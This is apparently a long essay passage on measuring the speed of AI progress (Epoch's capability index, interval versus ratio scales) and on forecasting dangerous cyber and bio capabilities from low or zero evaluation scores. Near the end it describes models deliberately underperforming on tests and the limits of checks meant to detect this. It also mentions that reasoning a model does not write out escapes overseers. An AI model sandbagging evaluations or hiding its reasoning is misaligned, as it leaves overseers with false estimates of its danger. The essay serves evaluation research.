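| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is so high because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6. A rate of 67.4 points a year over two months is a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been about 34 points a year.

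Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. It computed error bars by refitting the index on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks, and they were quite large for Mythos Preview. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure that model well. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic also made a mistake in the first published version of its index, assigning 130 points to the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the first. A mistake like this can change the number of points gained each year, but it changes both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

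By November there were more models to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the public case for acceleration rests on the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

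With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Adding recent internal models, which the public cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

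The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation must plausibly explain the increase. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

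### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the gap between first and second place may be a minute or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

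Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale. Claiming that progress has doubled in speed requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing two differences in ability. Claiming that one model is twice as able as another requires a ratio scale, and the ECI is not one because its zero is set by convention.

Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. Its guide to the index says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. On this view, the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself, but a change in that number shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. The guide adds that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

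The time horizon is a ratio scale of working time, but not necessarily of ability. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the pace has roughly doubled.

### Why test results do not fix the unit

Frederic Lord pointed out in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975) that the ability scale in item response theory is arbitrary in more than its zero and unit. Researchers can stretch the scale by different amounts in different places and still predict exactly the same answers, as long as they change the link function to match.

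Let g be any function that always rises, and define a new ability scale φ = g(θ). Replacing θ in the two-parameter formula with g⁻¹(φ), the old ability that corresponds to φ, gives:

P = σ(a(g⁻¹(φ) − b))

Every chance of success is the same as before, so no table of answers can favour one scale over the other. The new formula need not be complicated either. If φ = e^θ and β = e^b, it becomes:

P = φᵃ / (φᵃ + βᵃ)

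The next table shows one series of five models on three scales. The item has a difficulty of 3 on the original scale and a discrimination of 1.

| Year | Ability θ | Ability as e^θ | Ability as √θ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.41 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 2.00 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 148.4 | 2.24 | 88% |

Progress is steady on the first scale, exponential on the second and slowing on the third. All three predict the last column equally well, and would do so for any other item.

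On the original scale, every item curve has the same logistic shape apart from its position and steepness, while on the other two the shape varies from item to item. Requiring a common shape therefore settles the scale except for its zero and unit, but researchers impose that requirement because they want a simple formula. Lord examined a pattern in which harder items seemed to discriminate more sharply, and showed that a suitable change of scale could remove it.

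The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has made a broader objection to psychometrics since the 1990s. He argues that whether an attribute comes in equal units is a factual question. People can test this for length by laying rods end to end and checking that the lengths add up. Michell says psychometricians have assumed that mental abilities also come in equal units and have never tested it. A close fit between a formula and people's answers doesn't show that the units are equal, because an unevenly stretched scale would fit equally well.

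Defenders of the Rasch formula reply that data can test its claim to equal units. The claim would fail if real answers did not fit the formula's pattern, in which each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. Defenders also connect the formula to the theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. That theory shows how equal units can follow from the way two factors, here ability and difficulty, combine to produce an outcome.

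This defence does not apply to the ECI, because its benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 10 points adds 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the log-odds of answering test questions correctly. Equal gains in log-odds are not necessarily equal gains in mathematical or programming ability, which is what most people want to know about.

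Michell also found it odd that the Rasch model produces equal units only when answers are partly random, which makes the unit depend on how unreliable the test takers are. If test takers always succeeded on items below their ability and always failed on items above it, their answers would reveal only the order of people and items.

In 1971, the Dutch social scientist Robert Mokken proposed a method that needs no unit of ability. It assumes only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. A stricter version adds that item curves do not cross, so the items have the same order of difficulty for all test takers. These assumptions suit far more kinds of data than a logistic curve does, but they only allow models to be ranked and can't show how fast the best models are improving.

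### What a change of scale leaves intact

Some statements about progress hold on every smooth scale. Let θ(t) be the ability of the best model at time t, and let φ(t) = g(θ(t)) be the same ability on another scale. Since g is increasing, models rank in the same order on both scales.

For the same reason, the date when the best model first matched GPT-5 is the same on every scale, so we can compare how long two groups took to cover the same range. In Epoch's September data, the frontier went from o1's score to GPT-5's in 233 days. The best Chinese models first passed o1's score in July 2025 and GPT-5's in April 2026, 256 days later. They covered that range at nearly the same pace as the frontier had.

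The speed of progress on the new scale follows from the chain rule:

φ′(t) = g′(θ) × θ′(t)

Here g′ is the local amount of stretching. Suppose progress suddenly changes speed at some date without a jump in ability. Ability is almost the same just before and just after that date, so g′ is too, and it cancels when one speed is divided by the other. If the speed of progress doubles at that date on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them.

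Curvature has no such protection. Differentiating again gives:

φ″ = g″(θ) × (θ′)² + g′(θ) × θ″

If θ rises at a constant rate, θ″ is zero, but the first term still bends the curve on the new scale wherever the stretching changes. Average rates over long periods also depend on the scale, because they add up gains made at different levels of ability.

In the next example, ability C grows by 8 points a year until it reaches 130, then by 16 points a year. The stretched scale, 2^((C−130)/16), doubles with every 16 points. The compressed scale is 1 − 2^(−(C−130)/16).

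| Years from the break | Original scale | Stretched scale | Compressed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 114 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 122 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 130 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 146 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 162 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| Average yearly gain after the break, divided by the average before | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Speed just after the break, divided by speed just before | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who compared two-year averages could report a sixfold acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the scale. Only the comparison right at the break gives the same result on every scale, but it is also the noisiest because few models appear in any short period. Splitting Anthropic's trend at Opus 4.6 comes closest to this comparison, and the resulting ratio of 4.28 depends almost entirely on one model.

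Longer periods reduce the noise but rely more on each point of the scale being worth the same. If Anthropic's index was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025, METR's estimate covers about 24 points of progress before that month and 29 after it. If each point were really worth 1% more than the one below it, the ratio of average rates would be about 2.5 instead of 1.9. If each were worth 1% less, the ratio would be about 1.5. The scores can't rule out either possibility.

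Cancelling the speed-up would take a much stronger distortion. Each point would have to be worth about 2.4% less than the one before, so that the last point was worth little more than a quarter of the first. Even then, progress would appear to slow down, suddenly double in speed in October 2025, and slow down again.

All this assumes a sudden change. If progress sped up gradually, the evidence for acceleration is a curve, which a smooth change of scale could straighten. Epoch's April tests could not rule out a gradual speedup. Epoch prefers to describe the data with separate lines for reasoning and other models, which raises a different problem. The reasoning line starts with a jump, nearly 5 points above the other line in September 2024, so the two slopes cover different parts of the scale and changing the scale can change their ratio.

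### Whether newer benchmarks bend the scale

A change of scale can create a sudden change of speed only if the scale itself has a bend, and the ECI arguably has one. Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the best current models, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, as reasoning models did. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress could seem to speed up when models move on to them.

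Suppose ability rises steadily by one unit a year, and old benchmarks have a slope of 1 while new ones have a slope of 1.5. The log-odds of success then rise by 1 a year on the old benchmarks and by 1.5 on the new ones. An analyst who assigned every benchmark the same slope would conclude that progress had sped up by 50%.

The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope separately, so in principle it can correct for this by distinguishing a sharper test from a larger difference in ability. That requires models that took both old and new tests, and it assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve. Guessing floors, faulty items and uneven mixes of difficulty all violate that assumption. The penalty in the first version of the ECI also pulled the slopes towards one another.

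In one penalised fit of the index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Without the penalty, they were up to twice as steep. If twice is right, the penalised fit overstated gains on the newer tests by about a third, and Epoch's ratio of 1.85 would fall to about 1.4. This estimate is rough because removing the penalty also changes the estimated abilities.

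Steeper slopes can also support the opposite correction. If a unit of ability should have the same effect on the log-odds in every era, much as the Rasch formula requires, then points on the newer part of the scale would count for more, because they have a larger effect on the newer tests. With slopes 1.5 times as steep, the ratio would rise from 1.85 to about 2.8. Lord's change of scale, which removes the link between difficulty and discrimination, adjusts the scale in the same direction. The slopes alone therefore don't show whether the index overstates or understates the acceleration.

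The choice of test subjects may distort the scale more than the tests' slopes do. Because the ECI has only one dimension, adding hard coding tests tilts it towards models good at coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have generally done better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their overall index suggests. In a separate index for cybersecurity, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Whether a model looks like a leap or an ordinary step could therefore depend on the mix of subjects tested.

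METR's time horizon may contain a similar bend. The shortest tasks in its suite are single software actions that take people a few seconds, while most of the others are longer and have many steps. Models' scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the single actions run out. METR's formula gives each model one slope for all tasks, so it cannot allow for a difference between the two groups. One sign that this formula fits poorly is that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The curve fitted to the changed results is steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

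However, sharper discrimination alone does not explain the faster rise in scores. As the earlier examples showed, when a test covers a wide range of difficulty, the pace at which the average score rises depends mainly on how far apart the items are in difficulty. For METR's suite to create a false acceleration, doubling a task's length would have to add less difficulty among long tasks than among short ones. That is possible, but it is a separate claim from sharper discrimination.

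### How far other evidence supports the index

The index's rankings are stable. When Epoch added older models and refitted the index for its first study of acceleration, Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd place, and hardly any other model moved more than one place. This is good evidence for the order of the models but little evidence about the distances between them, because stretching the scale would leave every rank unchanged.

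The agreement between measures is more relevant. Epoch's first study found that METR's time horizon had also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, and its later study added the mathematics index. Measures with unrelated distortions would be unlikely to speed up at about the same time. But these measures are not independent, because the mathematics index reuses benchmarks that contribute to the ECI, and all three measures moved towards harder reasoning tasks in the same period. The rise of reasoning models could have caused a real speed-up, a change in the tests, or both.

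The index also predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line relating estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon. For the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation in that logarithm. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data.

Such predictions show that the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are almost linearly related. A bend in only one of the scales would tend to make this relation bend too, but a bend in both at the same place would not show up. The predictions can't establish that ECI points are equal, because a stretched index with a suitably curved line would predict the same horizons.

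A single test that stayed informative from well before 2024 until now would make claims of acceleration easier to check, because no one would have to join old benchmarks to new ones. WeirdML comes closest among Epoch's four measures. It has a shallow slope, so it covers a wide range of ability, and it shows no acceleration. Results from more of the older models would make that finding much more informative.

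## Forecasting a dangerous capability from low or zero scores

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. When every model scores zero on such a test, the testers want to know how long that will last. The capability could still be close, because models can easily fail every attempt in a short test only a year or two before they succeed half the time.

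### What twenty failures rule out

Suppose a hazardous task has a difficulty of 5 and a discrimination of 2, and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. At each date, testers give the best model 20 independent attempts.

| Time before even odds | Ability | Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 20 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 2 years | 3 | 1.8% | 70% |
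| 1 year | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 27% | 0.2% |
| None | 5 | 50% | about 0% |

Yearly tests would probably record no successes in the first two years, two or three in the third, and about ten in the fourth. Because the item curve is steep, the capability appears to arrive suddenly even though ability rose by the same amount each year.

If the true success rate were 14%, all 20 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, 20 failures therefore rule out rates above 14% but nothing lower. On this curve, the success rate reaches 14% about eleven months before it reaches 50%. The testers can conclude that a 50% success rate is at least eleven months away, but the result would also be consistent with a wait of ten years.

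More attempts give an earlier warning, though at a growing price.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Time from that rate to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1 month |
| 20 | 14% | 11 months |
| 100 | 3% | 21 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 35 months |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released optstop, a tool that keeps running attempts where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. For a hazardous task, testers would have to decide in advance how low a success rate they need to rule out, because a long run of failures can look stable well before it excludes a success rate of 1%.

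Even odds may also be the wrong point to watch. An attacker who can try 100 times has an even chance of at least one success when the rate per attempt is only 0.7%, which on this curve happens two and a half years before even odds on a single attempt. Testers who made 20 attempts at that point would see nothing but failures 87% of the time. (This assumes that the attacker's attempts are independent and that a failed one costs little and alerts nobody.)

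### How uncertain assumptions widen the range

Testers don't know the difficulty or discrimination of a task that no model has solved, and they can only guess how fast ability will grow. The next table starts from a model with an ability of 3 and varies the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Months until 10% success | Months until even odds | Chance that 20 attempts fail today |
|---|---|---|---|
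| None | 11 | 24 | 70% |
| Discrimination of 1 | already passed | 24 | 8% |
| Discrimination of 4 | 17 | 24 | 99% |
| Difficulty of 4 | already passed | 12 | 8% |
| Difficulty of 6 | 23 | 36 | 95% |
| Growth of 2 units a year | 5 | 12 | 70% |
| Growth of 0.5 units a year | 22 | 48 | 70% |
| Difficulty of 4, growth of 2 | already passed | 6 | 8% |
| Difficulty of 6, growth of 0.5 | 46 | 72 | 95% |

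If the difficulty estimate could be off by one unit and the growth rate by a factor of two, a two-year forecast becomes a range from six months to six years. The range is lopsided because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate takes 12 months off the forecast, while halving it adds 24.

The discrimination matters a great deal to anyone worried about a 10% success rate, though it does not change when the model reaches 50%. With a discrimination of 1, the model has already passed 10%.

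Twenty failures are evidence against the most alarming rows, where they would happen only 8% of the time, but they do little to separate the other rows. The result therefore makes the early end of the range less likely and barely changes the late end.

### Easier tasks and partial steps

A model of ability 3 has an even chance at a task of difficulty 3, and each attempt provides about 14 times as much information about its ability as an attempt at the hazardous task. Twenty attempts at the easier task give a standard error of 0.22 units, or just under three months of progress. A good early-warning test therefore needs tasks at a range of difficulties, so that some are always near the current model's ability, and several tasks at each level in case one is unusual.

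AISI tests specific cyber skills at four difficulty levels. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. This rise was visible long before models could complete the hardest tasks.

A more recent case comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by predicted difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top group, Elite.

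Scores on the easier tasks measure a model's ability, but not how much more ability the hazardous task needs. One way to estimate that is to divide the hazardous task into steps. If it has four equally hard steps, a model with a 1.8% chance of completing the whole task has about a 37% chance on each step. Twenty attempts at each step would take about as much work as 20 attempts at the whole task, but would typically produce about seven successes per step rather than none at all. Multiplying the four success rates then gives an estimate of the model's chance of completing the whole task.

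*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this "milestone" method, which researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed. The test used ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and each step in a task depended on the one before. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, made 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone. Each milestone attempt started from a successful run of the earlier milestones.

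The method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the model gave the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. But when only the final answer counted, as is usual in practice, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

The estimates were too low because models solved tasks by routes that the fixed list of milestones didn't cover. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error is likely to be worse for an open-ended job such as a cyberattack. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a version of the work on the Alignment Forum, adds that following a single reference solution gives only a lower bound on the true rate, which may be many orders of magnitude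 higher.

DeepMind's other method fared worse. At each step, an expert goes through the model's possible next actions, from most to least probable, and picks the first one that makes progress. If that action is ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the model's first choice is always right, each step halves the estimate, so a ten-step task that the model would nearly always complete gets an estimate of 0.1%. In the experiments, the estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

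Both errors make a model look less dangerous than it is. Milestones still help evaluators notice progress and find the step where a model gets stuck, but the product of the steps' success rates isn't an upper limit on the danger.

### Predicting rare behaviour from many small chances

A model that has never produced a dangerous answer may still have a measurable probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to predict how a model would behave when it received far more queries than its developer could test.

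For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. These probabilities vary widely, and most of the danger comes from the few highest. Let q be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that q follows a simple law when n is large:

−ln q = c × n^(−s)

They estimated the constants c and s from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then used c and s to predict q for larger n.

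Suppose q is 0.01% for one query in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. Then −ln q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, q will be about 0.6% for one query in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000. A tester who took one answer from each of 1,000 such queries might see no failures.

In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all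 the queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a developer can compute directly from the model. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for key information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce that information in more than half of its answers.

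The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers adapt to what works. It also predicts how a fixed model will behave as more people use it, not how a more capable successor will behave. For the hazardous task above, it could help estimate a success rate of 0.1% today, but testers would still need a growth rate to predict when that will reach 50%.

### Training a weaker model on the task

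Testers can also forecast a capability by making the task easier for current models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a lower level of general training than models that saw only a few examples in their prompts, and using more fine-tuning examples lowered that level further.

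In the worked example, fine-tuning might reduce the task's difficulty from 5 to 3, giving a model of ability 3 an even chance of success. Testers would repeat the fine-tuning with fewer and fewer examples, measure how the difficulty rose, and extrapolate to estimate the difficulty without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues measured general training by pretraining loss. They described the loss at which a model starts to beat chance, E, as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples D:

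E = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted this formula to checkpoints of a language model with 3 billion parameters that scored near chance on four benchmarks. They then checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which scored higher. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss.

To see how early the method would have worked, the researchers removed the later checkpoints and repeated the prediction. On MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed to beat chance. On CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA, it needed about half. One GSM8K prediction failed although an earlier one had succeeded, probably because of noise.

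If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Ord cites, a quarter of the compute means a year's warning and half means six months. If better algorithms also keep making training more efficient, those warnings shrink to about seven months and three months. By contrast, when smaller models already scored above chance, OpenAI predicted the results of a model with a thousand times as much compute.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast from scores close to zero. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers predicted that models in the same series would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody could test the prediction.

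Fine-tuning may help less with long tasks that combine many skills, and most of the hazards that worry governments involve such tasks. It also requires examples of the task, so developers would have to collect examples of the dangerous activity or find a harmless substitute that is equally hard.

### Estimating ability from related tasks

Related tasks can show how fast a model is approaching success on a task it still fails. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, estimates models' hazardous knowledge from 3,773 multiple-choice questions. It assumes a 25% chance of guessing correctly and estimates each question's difficulty from how often 12 models answered it correctly. AISI uses hierarchical statistical models, which account for the grouping of attempts by task and of tasks by broader skill area. Neither approach can estimate the difficulty of a task that no model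 has solved, so that estimate has to come from expert judgment or from how long the task takes people.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting scores on a benchmark where models already score above zero. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict such scores. Two predicted scores directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

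They tested the methods on 38 models by hiding the later results and predicting them from the earlier ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using a summary of other benchmark scores as an intermediate step reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using Elo ratings instead, which come from users choosing between two models' answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. They used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model had a rating.

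The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Cybench (professional hacking exercises), and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 means matching an expert). Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast from their own simple agent software and a high one that included the best published results. At about the same time, 421 people made predictions in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median predictions and the actual results.

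| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast somewhat overestimated performance on software repairs and greatly underestimated performance on hacking. The forecasts for both skills came from the same Elo trend, so part of the error may be due to cyber skills growing faster than general ability. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than they forecast, because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. Their backtests sometimes looked only two months ahead, which is too short a time to reveal such a change.

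They also forecast when models would reach certain scores. For 90% on Cybench, the central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For expert level on RE-Bench, the central date was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that level by the end of 2025, though the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The result fell inside the interval, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans nearly eight years, which also makes it not much help in planning.

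The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. That one outcome doesn't make 30% a bad forecast, but Epoch AI found from the forecasters' written explanations that many had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

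### How trends in cyber ability outran the forecasts

AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at 80% reliability instead of 50%, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

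Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, which would be complete in December 2028 at the first rate and August 2027 at the second. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and a perfect record on them is compatible with a success rate of only about 61% on tasks of that kind. Still, defenders relying on the slower forecasts would have thought they had years.

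The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The trend therefore did not depend on one unusual result, but this check did not indicate that the next two models would break it. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss. Its researchers measure the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because overseers cannot read unwritten reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They roughly estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

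These cases suggest that a range based only on scatter around past results is too narrow, and that forecasters should also allow for a change in the growth rate. Forecasts can also overestimate progress, as the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified did.

Results from the most capable closed models can give early warning of what open models, which anyone can download, will later be able to do. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

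### When tests can no longer rule out danger

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, just as a zero gives only an upper limit. Suppose the hardest task in a test has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2, and a model succeeds on all 20 attempts. Its true success rate could be as low as 86%, which puts its ability at about 3.9 or higher. The testers cannot tell whether it has reached the level of 5 that the hazardous task requires.

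Some of the most important tests can no longer measure models' abilities precisely. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. When there is no limit on how much text models may process, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

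Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour for the people it times, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can set aside that much time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where older benchmarks consist of isolated, staged exercises.

Developers therefore cannot always rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as defined in its safety framework, in its coming Astra model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more generally that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

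*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer can treat a new model as acceptably safe if it consistently scores below one that has already passed a full assessment. This comparison doesn't help with a model that sets new records.

The way a model solves easy tasks may also help predict how it would do on hard ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with questions from older benchmarks that the best earlier models had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared newer models' correct solutions with those of earlier models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict the newer models' ability on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error of these predictions was 5.3 times smaller than when the researchers assumed that each new model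 was as able as the average earlier one.

The method did less well in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. It can therefore fail when a new kind of training makes ability jump, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

### Why a low score may not mean low danger

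A model may fail a task that it could do with better software or more tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software. If better software raised the log-odds of success on the hazardous task by the same amount, a 50% chance of success would come about seven months earlier. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. In its larger simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million, and performance would probably still improve beyond that.

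Some models may also underperform on purpose. Item response theory can partly detect this, because a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution on only some of the items in HarmBench, the test of harmful requests. The check caught at least 80% of these cases but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It is not suited to a model that holds back equally on everything, because spotting that requires an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, which testers don't have for a new model. It also can't help when a model fails every item, because there is no pattern to examine.

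Forecasters who use scores on related tasks assume that the hazardous task depends on the same ability. If it also depends on a skill those tasks don't test, such as operating a computer or guiding laboratory work, a model could become dangerous with little change in its scores on them. The Frontier Model Forum advises separate assessments when a model gains a new kind of ability, even if its benchmark scores are lower than those of other models.

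Finally, harm depends on more than whether a model can do a task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should rest on expected harm, which also depends on how people could misuse a model and on the terms of its release. Ten thousand attempts at a success rate of 1.8% lead to about 180 successes, while a hundred attempts at 50% lead to 50. A widely available model two years away from a 50% success rate could therefore do more damage than a tightly restricted one that has reached it. Defences can also reduce harm. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker already has access, so success there does not establish that a model could break into a well-protected company.

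Many hazards depend on how much more a person can do with the model's help. Trials with human participants can measure this directly, but they may take months, and by then developers have released newer models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to the extra harm people could do. Developers would then estimate each new version's risk from its scores, and run new trials as spot checks or when the estimate crosses a set limit. This would work only if the benchmarks stayed hard enough to distinguish new models and the relation held for models that work in new ways.

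## Whether pretraining loss can warn of new capabilities

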